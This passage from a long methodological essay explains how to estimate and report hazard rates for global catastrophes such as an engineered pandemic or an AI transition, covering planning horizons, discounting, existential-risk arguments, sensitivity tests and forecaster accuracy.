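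That average is probably too high for today, because software automation has to come first. The median date alone does not determine f(0). Suppose one forecaster thinks the transition is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and another thinks the same of the period between three and seven years from now. Both have a median of five years. With c at 10%, the first forecaster's current hazard rate is 1% a year, and the second's is zero. After three years, the second forecaster's rate jumps to 2.5% a year, and it keeps rising until the transition happens. To estimate today's rate, one should therefore ask forecasters for the probability that the transition will happen within the next year.

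Each year without the transition can change the forecast of when it will happen, but is not evidence about c, because nobody has been through the transition yet. Experience with current AI systems is evidence about c only if those systems behave like later ones. Any danger from systems already in use is a separate state risk, whose rate the analyst adds to c × f(0).

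## From today's rate to a planning horizon

A hazard rate describes the danger at one moment, so a planner deciding whether to stock protective equipment or start a long research programme has to turn it into a planning horizon, the length of time for which it makes sense to plan. The horizon depends heavily on the rule the planner uses and on how they treat uncertainty about the rate, and the same ranges for N and p can give a horizon of 7 years or 14,000 years.

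### Rules for setting a horizon

Four rules are useful, and each suits a different decision:

| Rule | Definition | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a chosen risk | The T at which 1 − S(T) reaches a level P | Setting a deadline for a safeguard |
| Median time | The T at which S(T) is one half | Naming a single date |
| Mean waiting time | The average of all possible waiting times | Adding up something that accrues every year until the catastrophe |
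| Weight at year T | S(T) + v × (1 − S(T)) | Comparing a cost now with a benefit in T years |

Suppose a government will accept at most a 10% chance that the pandemic arrives before new vaccine factories are ready. The time to 10% risk is then its deadline for finishing the factories. The government must choose the 10% threshold by deciding how much danger to accept, since it can't be derived from evidence about the rate. The median time is a poor deadline because the catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened by then.

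The weight suits most ordinary plans. In its formula, v is the ratio of the benefit if the catastrophe has happened to the benefit if it has not. Human extinction would leave nobody to benefit, so v is 0 and the weight is S(T). A railway would keep part of its value after the pandemic in the worked example, which could leave nine tenths of humanity alive, so its v is between 0 and 1. Protective equipment would be worth more in a pandemic than without one, so its v is above 1.

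### The rules in the worked example

The table shows the number of years until the cumulative risk reaches 10% and 50%. In the top row we treat the mean rate of 1.42% a year as though it were known, and in the bottom row we do the same with the median rate of 0.1%. In the middle row we account for uncertainty in the rate by averaging the survival probability over all possible rates.

| | 10%, constant rate | 50%, constant rate | 10%, doubling every two years | 50%, doubling every two years |
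|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate treated as known | 7 | 49 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Uncertainty kept | 19 | 590 | 5.8 | 15.4 |
| Median rate treated as known | 105 | 693 | 10.5 | 15.8 |

The middle row is the right one to plan with. The top row contains the same mistake as Johnston's coin model of nuclear war, so it overstates the risk. The bottom row leaves out the high rates, so it understates the risk over the next few decades.

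At 50%, the middle row is much closer to the bottom row than to the top. Whether the catastrophe happens within 590 years depends mainly on whether the true rate is above or below the middle of the distribution, and it hardly matters how high the highest rates are. The cumulative risks show the same pattern:

| Period | Mean rate treated as known | Uncertainty kept | Median rate treated as known |
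|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 15 years | 19% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 76% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | almost 100% | 58% | 63% |

These figures use the original ranges for N and p. If those ranges do not already account for the past ten years without a catastrophe, and the rate has been constant over that period, then accounting for those years raises the time to 10% risk from 19 to 31 years and lowers the risk over the next ten years from 6.5% to 4%.

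The times to 10% risk vary less across the rows if the rate grows. The longest is 14 times the shortest if the rate is constant, but less than three times the shortest if it doubles every two years.

### Why the mean waiting time is 14,000 years

The mean waiting time in the worked example is about 14,000 years, which is the average of 1/λ over the possible rates. Dividing one by the average rate, 1.42% a year, gives 71 years instead, which would be the mean waiting time if the rate were known.

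A few very low rates produce the difference. The lowest 1% of the possible rates, those below about one in 210,000 a year, account for 49% of the mean waiting time. Similarly, the highest 1% account for 49% of the mean rate.

Neither 71 years nor 14,000 years is a good deadline. The catastrophe has about a 21% chance of happening within 71 years and about an 89% chance of happening within 14,000 years. The mean waiting time of 14,000 years is the right number only for estimating a total that grows with each safe year, such as the number of years in which people will consult a permanent archive. It is also correct only if the rate stays constant for hundreds of thousands of years. If the rate instead doubles every two years, the mean falls to about 15 years.

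### Catastrophe risk as a discount rate

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones because people may be richer later, so an extra pound would matter less to them, and because people are impatient. A separate reason is that nobody may be there to receive the benefit. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant δ, a benefit t years away has a weight of exp(−δt), the same as if it were discounted at a rate of δ.

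The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, used this argument. It rejected impatience as a reason to care less about future generations and kept only the chance that they will not exist, which it set at 0.1% a year. That implies an almost 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. The Review said this seems high, since humanity would have been remarkably lucky to survive this long at that rate. It added that a rate of 1.5%, which may sound like ordinary impatience, would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century.

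Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, agrees with Stern that future welfare should be discounted only for the chance that it never comes about, but puts the rate at about 0.01% a year. The two rates give similar weights to welfare a century from now, 90% at Stern's rate and 99% at Ng's. For welfare 10,000 years from now, the weights are about 0.0045% and 37%.

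Someone who finds both figures equally credible might average them and discount at 0.055% a year. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, shows why this is wrong. He wrote about interest rates, but the mathematics is the same. What should be averaged is the discount factor, exp(−rt), and not the rate r. If the possible rates rⱼ have probabilities pⱼ, the average factor is

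A(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−rⱼt),

and the rate at which it shrinks at time t is

R(t) = Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ exp(−rⱼt) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−rⱼt).

As t grows, the terms with high rates shrink fastest, so R(t) falls towards the lowest possible rate. With equal confidence in Stern's and Ng's figures, the results are:

| Years ahead | Weight, factors averaged | Effective rate at that time | Weight at a fixed 0.055% |
|---|---|---|---|
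| 100 | 95% | 0.053% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 0.036% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 0.011% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.010% | 0.4% |

R(t) also gives the estimated hazard rate after t years without a catastrophe. In the worked example, the estimate falls to 0.036% per year after a thousand such years and keeps falling towards zero, because a lognormal distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

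Economists argued for years over whether Weitzman had averaged the right quantity. Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% or 5% for the next century, with equal probability. Averaging what a pound in a hundred years is worth today gives an effective rate of 1.7%. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging what a pound today will be worth in a hundred years gives 4.3%, and that this figure rises towards the highest possible rate as the horizon lengthens. Freeman (2010) argued that Weitzman was right, because the rule based on future values can reject projects that would make people better off on average. The puzzle does not arise for hazard rates, because the probability of surviving to time t is the average of exp(−λt), not of exp(+λt).

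HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British guidance for judging public spending, sets a discount rate of 3.5% a year, which includes 1% for "catastrophic risk". That 1% is an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in their calculations, such as disruption from natural disasters. It also contains a small premium because most projects bring larger benefits when the economy is doing well. It should not be read as a rate of extinction, since a 1% annual chance of extinction would mean a 63% chance of humanity dying out within a century. The overall discount rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, because the values behind it are uncertain.

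A catastrophe that leaves people alive but poorer can lower the discount rate instead of raising it, because help is worth more to people who have lost a great deal. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommends subtracting half a percentage point from the basic rate to account for possible severe economic shocks. It recommends a rate of 3% for most projects and 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects such as pandemic preparedness that bring the most benefit when society is in trouble. The review is independent advice, not government policy.

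### Does a high rate shorten humanity's horizon?

The choice of discount rate matters most to people who want to protect humanity's distant future. If the risk of extinction is high, preventing one catastrophe may gain little time, however urgent it seems, because humanity may soon die out from some other cause.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, works this out with a model in which humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

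(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

The sum is 4 centuries if r is 20% and 99 centuries if r is 1%. If we lower the risk by a in this century alone, the first factor in every term rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + a, and the sum rises by a/r. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 5 years to humanity's expected future if r is 20%, and 100 years if r is 1%. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip", because people who argue that the risk is high may be weakening their own case for reducing it.

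Thorstad applies the model to a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current value. Suppose the biological risk is 0.5% a century, the population stays at ten billion, and the programme has no effect beyond this century. Each year of life saved then costs about $1,000 if the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, and about $50 if it is 1%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so whether the programme is cost-effective by that standard depends on the total risk.

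He also warns against describing a change in risk over an immense period as though it were small. Humanity would need a constant risk below two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, and that risk is about 100,000 times lower than the estimates of 15% to 20% for this century.

Whether a higher risk makes prevention less valuable depends on what we hold fixed. In Thorstad's model, cutting r by a tenth of its value adds a tenth of a century, however high r is. Ng likewise finds that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower our willingness to reduce it. He compares extinction to a house fire. If your house is more likely to burn down, you should spend less on decorating it and more on clearing a firebreak around it.

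The usual reply to Thorstad is that the present may be a temporary time of perils. If the risk fell to 0.1% in each later century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would add 1,000 years instead of 5. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore the case for prevention, but he doubts it will happen.

A fall in the risk can matter even if we are not confident it will happen. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain is about 104 years, and 96% of it comes from the less likely case. This is Weitzman's result in another form. A high rate today therefore implies a short horizon for humanity only if we are nearly certain that the rate will stay high.

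The reply also has a weakness, because the expected gain depends on the lowest rates we consider possible, just as the mean waiting time does. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century would add 10,000 years, and nobody has good evidence about whether that chance is 1%, 0.1% or zero. Thorstad's argument undermines precise claims that prevention is enormously valuable, but it does not show that the value is small.

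### A ministry buying equipment for ten years

Most planners have much shorter horizons. Suppose a British ministry can spend £1 billion on protective equipment that lasts ten years. If the pandemic in the worked example happens in that time, the equipment will prevent £20 billion of losses, and otherwise it will do nothing. The life of the equipment sets the horizon, so the ministry needs to estimate only the cumulative risk over those ten years.

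At a risk of 6.5%, the equipment prevents £1.3 billion of losses on average and is worth buying. A ministry that used the median rate would get a risk of 1% and an average saving of £0.2 billion, and would decide against buying the equipment. A ministry that treated the mean rate as known would expect to save £2.6 billion.

Discounting makes less difference. If the pandemic comes within the ten years, it does so after about four years on average, so the £1.3 billion becomes about £1.1 billion at HM Treasury's 3.5% discount rate and £1.2 billion at the 1.5% that Freeman and Groom propose. Their lower rate makes more sense here because part of the 3.5% is an allowance for catastrophes, and it is odd to value equipment less because of the event that makes it useful.

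The decision to buy is close. If ten years without a pandemic have lowered the ten-year risk to 4%, the average saving is only £0.8 billion and the ministry should not buy. But the equipment would probably also help in milder, more frequent pandemics, which the worked example leaves out. A ministry should include their rates and savings in the calculation before it decides.

If the rate doubles every two years, the ten-year risk is 24%, and the average saving before discounting is nearly £5 billion. Slightly more than half of the total hazard then falls in the last two years, when equipment with an eight-year life would already have expired. The ministry should therefore pay extra for equipment that lasts longer or spread its purchases over several years.

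### A foundation deciding when to spend

A foundation that wants to prevent the pandemic can make grants now or invest the money and make larger grants later. If the pandemic comes first, the money is too late. With a yearly return i after inflation, a pound that the foundation spends after T years is worth

(1 + i)^T × S(T)

pounds spent today, provided that later grants are as effective as present ones. If the hazard rate were known and constant, the rule would be simple: invest when the return is higher than the hazard rate, and spend when it is lower.

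Inflation-protected British government bonds yield about 2% a year, according to Freeman and Groom. After ten years at 2%, the fund is 22% larger and has a 93.5% chance of being in time, so waiting multiplies its value by 1.14. Treating the mean rate as known would give only 1.06, because it leaves out the good chance that the true rate is low.

If the rate doubles every two years, waiting ten years multiplies the value by 0.93, a loss for the foundation. The best time to spend is about four years from now, but waiting until then gains less than 2%, and waiting more than seven years is worse than spending now. A small error in the growth rate could erase that gain. A foundation that suspects fast growth should therefore spend now unless it expects to learn something valuable by waiting.

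These results assume that the money is useless after the pandemic. That may be right for grants to prevent it, but a foundation that pays for schools would still have good uses for its money, so it has less reason to hurry. Better opportunities later would also favour waiting. But early grants can train people whose work builds up over the years, and a comparison with bond yields leaves that out.

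### Research that takes fifteen years

In the worked example, a research programme that takes fifteen years to produce its benefit has a 91.4% chance of finishing before the pandemic. If the pandemic would destroy the whole benefit, £100 of benefit in year fifteen should count as £91 before any other discounting.

Discounting the £100 at 3.5% a year and then multiplying by 91.4% counts the risk twice, because the 3.5% already includes 1% for catastrophic risk. That method values the £100 at £60 today before the multiplication and £55 after it. Without the 1%, the discount rate is 2.5%, and the values are £69 and £63. This correction is rough, because the 1% covers more than pandemics.

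Suppose the rate doubles every two years and stops growing in year fifteen, when everyone with the relevant training has become a capable actor. The programme's chance of finishing in time then falls to 52%. For research unrelated to the hazard, such as arthritis research, this is a strong reason to prefer projects that would produce results sooner.

Growth in the hazard rate can make research that would prevent the pandemic more valuable, as with Ng's firebreak, while making the arthritis research less valuable. Suppose the programme halves the hazard rate from year fifteen onwards. With a constant rate, it raises the chance of getting through 25 years without the pandemic by 1.5 percentage points, from 88.2% to 89.7%. With growth, it raises that chance by about 7 points, from about 30% to 37%. The programme is less likely to finish in time when the rate is growing, but there is much more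 danger left for it to prevent.

Growth in the hazard rate also makes partial results more valuable. If the programme could deliver something useful after five years, that result would have a 92% chance of arriving in time even with growth. A director who expects the rate to rise should look for early results but need not give up the fifteen-year goal.

### Long plans with a short horizon

A horizon is the point at which the cumulative risk reaches a chosen level, and benefits continue after it. In the worked example, the 10% horizon is 19 years from now, so there is a 90% chance that the pandemic will not have happened by then. Even if it has, most people will probably be alive, and many long projects will still be useful to them.

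People's impatience often shortens plans much more than the risk of catastrophe does. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year. At that rate, saving 87 lives 20 years from now is worth as much as saving one now. In the worked example, the risk that the pandemic comes first would justify a ratio of only about 1.1 to one.

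Reducing the risk of catastrophe does not always require a long planning horizon. Baum surveyed the main threats and found that nearly all of them could strike in the near future, so preventing them would protect people alive now. Many precautions also have other benefits. Better public health systems, for instance, help against ordinary diseases. Planners can often add these precautions to work they are already doing, much as towns include hurricane protection in their general planning.

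Baum accepts that some measures require too much sacrifice to justify in this way, such as building advanced refuges or giving up a dangerous technology altogether. Whether they are worthwhile may depend on how much weight we give the distant future, and therefore on how long we think humanity will last if it survives the present danger.

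## Testing and reporting the estimate

Readers who have to act on a hazard rate usually can't rebuild the model behind it. But they can ask how much the estimate changes when an assumption changes, whether the sources describe the same event, and what would happen if the argument itself were wrong.

### Inputs that move together

In the worked example we assumed that N and p are independent. To test this, an analyst draws z₁ and z₂ as before but replaces z₂ with ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·z₂, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of N and p. The median rate stays at 0.1% a year, while the variance of log₁₀ λ becomes

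0.6² + 0.8² + 2ρ × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1 + 0.96ρ.

| Correlation | Mean rate | Mean rate after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| 0 | 1.42% | 0.48% |
| +0.5 | 5.1% | 0.59% |

A positive correlation between N and p is plausible if cheap automated laboratories would both bring in more people and make each attempt more likely to succeed. A negative correlation can arise if the analyst is unsure whom to count as "capable", because counting everyone with a relevant doctorate gives a larger N and a smaller p than counting only experienced virologists.

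Before the update, the choice of correlation changes the mean by a factor of nearly 13. Ten years without a catastrophe reduce this to a factor of two, because they make very high rates less likely. The test therefore matters most for a danger that is new, or one growing so fast that its past provides little evidence about its present rate.

Many reports vary one input at a time, which cannot reveal this problem. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a study of possible long-term futures for civilisation, uses this method in seven scenarios prone to collapse, moving each parameter that people could control from a low to a high value while holding the others fixed. The method is good for finding which input matters most, which can change with the scenario. In one of the seven, it is the hazard rate, because outside dangers cause the collapse there instead of resource depletion. In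 the worked example, moving N across its 90% range with p at its median gives rates from 0.01% to 1% a year, and moving p with N at its median gives 0.005% to 2%. Setting both to the top of their ranges gives 20% a year, far above the highest rate in either sweep.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also mislead when the steps are correlated. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver assumed that Donald Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest, and so gave him a 2% chance of winning, but Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between the stages, since whatever helps a candidate through the early stages will probably help in the later ones. Safeguards can also fail together. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity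 and an AI catastrophe. He argues that for someone with no view about how well each layer works, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

### Cutting the tail

Much of the mean can come from very high rates. To test how much the estimate depends on them, the analyst removes all rates above some limit, rescales the remaining probabilities and reports the new mean. The analyst should give a reason for the limit, such as that higher rates are impossible or that the record has refuted them.

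Impossible values of N matter little in the worked example. If capable actors can come only from Righetti's 150,000 or so people with doctorates in laboratory biology, removing every draw with a higher N lowers the mean from 1.42% to 1.40%. The very high rates come mostly from combinations of fairly high values of N and p, neither of which looks absurd by itself.

Updating on quiet years handles refuted rates better than a sharp limit does, but a cutoff is still a useful check after the update. Removing all rates above 10% a year lowered the original mean to 0.55%, but it lowers the mean after ten quiet years only from 0.48% to 0.43%. If removing rates that nobody has argued for cuts a published mean by more than half, the estimate mostly reflects the shape of the assumed distribution.

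### The event and the period

A model often takes one input from a survey about extinction and another from a study of smaller disasters. Clancy describes a simple way to check whether such inputs are consistent. If forecasters give a 5% chance of a major pandemic by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from a pandemic by 2100, their estimates imply that any major pandemic would kill everyone. Hardly anyone believes this, so such a pair of estimates suggests that the forecasters understood the questions differently or did not compare their answers.

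Conditional probabilities cause similar trouble. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a civilisation could recover from a long collapse, so collapse and permanent loss need separate probabilities. An estimate of the chance of recovery assumes that a collapse has happened. If a collapse has a 2% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being permanent once it happens, the chance of a permanent collapse is 0.2%. Someone who quoted the 10% as the overall chance of a permanent collapse would overstate it by a factor of fifty.

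Expert review can miss mistakes about the period a risk estimate covers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might produce a particle that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One group put the risk below two in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years and said that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, explains that the second claim does not follow from the first. Over 50 million decades, a risk of two in 100 million per decade adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1, so the bound would allow a 63% chance of destroying the planet in that time.

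Kent also stresses that the physicists calculated an upper bound. The true risk could be far lower, or zero, so nobody should enter the bound in a model as a best guess. He adds that even the bound sounds less reassuring when expressed as an expected loss of up to 120 deaths.

Even the format of a question can greatly change the answers. titotal cites two surveys of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the organisers asked for percentages, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. At least one of these medians must be badly wrong, so a report that relies on a survey should quote the question.

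### Rival models

All the tests so far keep the model and change its inputs. Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) instead kept much of the evidence and changed the shape of the hazard rate. He compared three structures: one with a temporary time of perils, one in which civilisation moves at random between several conditions with competing causes of collapse, and one in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Across the three, his median estimates of the chance of collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls deliberately ill-posed, ranged from about 1% to about 49%.

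He allowed the rates to be correlated, used Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound for natural extinction, and updated the models on the Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. Even so, almost all of the spread came from the choice of model structure. The lowest and highest medians correspond to average rates of 0.001% and 0.067% a year over the thousand years.

The forecasts could not settle the matter partly because they concern extinction, while the models concern collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter for the relation between the two, but the data contained almost no information about it, so the update barely changed his estimate. He concludes that any single figure for such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's structural assumptions. That is fair for a thousand years, but less so for today's rate.

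Sotos gives an example in which the model's structure changes the median lifetime but not today's hazard rate. Under a constant hazard rate, a median lifetime of 600 years means a rate of 0.12% a year. If the number of capable actors instead grows by 1% a year from the same starting point, today's rate is still 0.12%, but the median lifetime falls to about 190 years.

A model's structure affects the estimate of today's rate when it changes how much past years count, as when we let the rate in the worked example double every two years. If nobody could have engineered such a pandemic until a year ago, only one year without one counts as evidence, and the estimate is 0.94%, about twice the figure for a constant rate over ten years.

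### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst can compare several models and still have made a mistake that affects all of them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

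P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the estimate. The total is about a thousand times higher than the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

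A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The argument for the collider's safety had around 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is far larger than a risk of two in 100 million.

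Mistakes also happen when the theory is good and the stakes are obvious. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues' main example of a flawed safety argument is more debatable than they suggest. They say the collider ran for five years on the basis of a report that ignored the anthropic shadow, until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. If Thomas is right that the shadow is an illusion, Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was itself mistaken, though the case would still show how easily capable people misjudge such arguments.

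A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues answer that a calculated figure of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it and a great deal above. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of defeat at one in a billion. Most of the real chance of defeat comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

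For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be small, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. This holds only if flaws are rare, which would be an optimistic assumption for a model as simple as N·p. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model in the worked example is badly wrong. The estimate falls from 0.48% to 0.43% if the true rate in that case is zero, but rises to 0.73% if it is 3%. A possible flaw can therefore raise even this estimate much more than it can lower it.

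A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that black holes unable to evaporate would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could, dense stars would already have shown the danger. If three such arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But people often overestimate how reliable their arguments are. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies Ord and colleagues' point to courts, notes that a physicist discussing such risks in a talk spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure.

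Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, having a team of critics challenge the team that made the estimate, and checking what the model predicts about smaller, more frequent events. The worked example allows the last kind of check. If one serious attempt in 100 kills a tenth of humanity, a rate of 0.48% a year implies that a capable actor makes a serious attempt about every two years. An analyst who finds no trace of such attempts should lower the estimate or explain why each attempt would be more likely to succeed.

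### What the forecasters' record tests

When the inputs come from judgement, readers will want to know how accurate that judgement has been. Forecasters have recently done badly on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the test was small, and a reader of the article pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen.

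The Persuasion Tournament's participants made similar errors in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four measures, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. These surprises share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they count for less than four independent failures would.

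They suggest that forecasters' ranges are too narrow but do not measure by how much. A median can be wrong even when the range around it is wide enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own ranges and found that three of five outcomes fell inside them, while the other two showed much faster progress than he had allowed for. That is weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow, because someone whose ranges contain the truth four times in five would still miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

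*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that one person's range is not enough. It found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's answers and half from disagreement between experts, so a single expert's range leaves out about half of the variation. If the range for p in the worked example came from one expert, doubling its variance to allow for the others would raise the mean rate from 1.42% to 7.7% a year, although ten quiet years would then lower it to about 0.6%.

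None of this tests forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so short-range accuracy does not show whether the more or less worried forecasters are right. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts were made hours to years ahead.

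Testing the estimate by waiting for more results would take too long. If one forecaster puts the rate at 0.1% a year and another at 1%, each year without a catastrophe favours the first by a factor of only 1.009, so it takes 77 such years to double the odds that the first is right. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts after it happens. AI forecasters do not remove this difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their success declines on other kinds.

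### False precision

Critics conclude that such numbers do more harm than good, because a calculation makes a guess look like a measurement. Their view is supported by a story Kent tells about the 1940s, when physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The scientific analysis contained no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

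titotal thinks that estimates of existential risk are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. He also warns against treating a moderate number as a modest one. Imagine someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next fifty years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific figure is about one in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Thorstad makes a related complaint in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* on his blog Reflective Altruism. If a claim is implausible to begin with and nobody has offered enough evidence for it, people who give it a substantial probability anyway have not supplied the missing argument.

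The usual reply is that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also gave warnings without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that every decision contains an implicit forecast. The ministry in the worked example can spend £1 billion to prevent £20 billion of losses. If it considers only money and decides not to spend, it is acting as though the ten-year risk were below 5%.

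This reply is right, but it establishes less than its supporters sometimes assume. The ministry's decision implies only a judgment about which side of 5% the risk is on, and having to choose provides no new evidence. If every reasonable model gave a risk of 0.01%, or every one gave 40%, a rough estimate would be enough. But the ministry's two estimates, 4% and 6.5%, fall on either side of the threshold, and reporting only 6.5% would hide that. The reply also doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, because an estimate needed for a decision still has to be supported by reasons.

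### What to state

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed six global threats for the US Department of Homeland Security. Its summaries estimate likelihoods only where feasible and also describe what causes each risk. This is a sensible practice, because a reader can use an account of the causes even when nobody can defend a number. When analysts do give a number, they should supply enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. For the worked example, that could look like this:

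| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | A deliberately released engineered pandemic that kills at least 10% of humanity |
| Date | October 2026 |
| Model | Capable actors × yearly chance per actor, independent of each other, with a constant rate over the past ten years |
| Ranges (90%) | 100 to 10,000 actors; 1 in 21 million to 1 in 48,000 per actor; illustrative, before counting quiet years |
| Average used | Arithmetic mean after ten quiet years: about 0.5% a year |
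| Share from the tail | About 12% of the mean comes from rates above 10% a year |
| Correlated inputs | 0.3% at a correlation of −0.5; 0.6% at +0.5 |
| Rival models | 0.7% if the rate has doubled every two years; 0.9% if the danger is only a year old |
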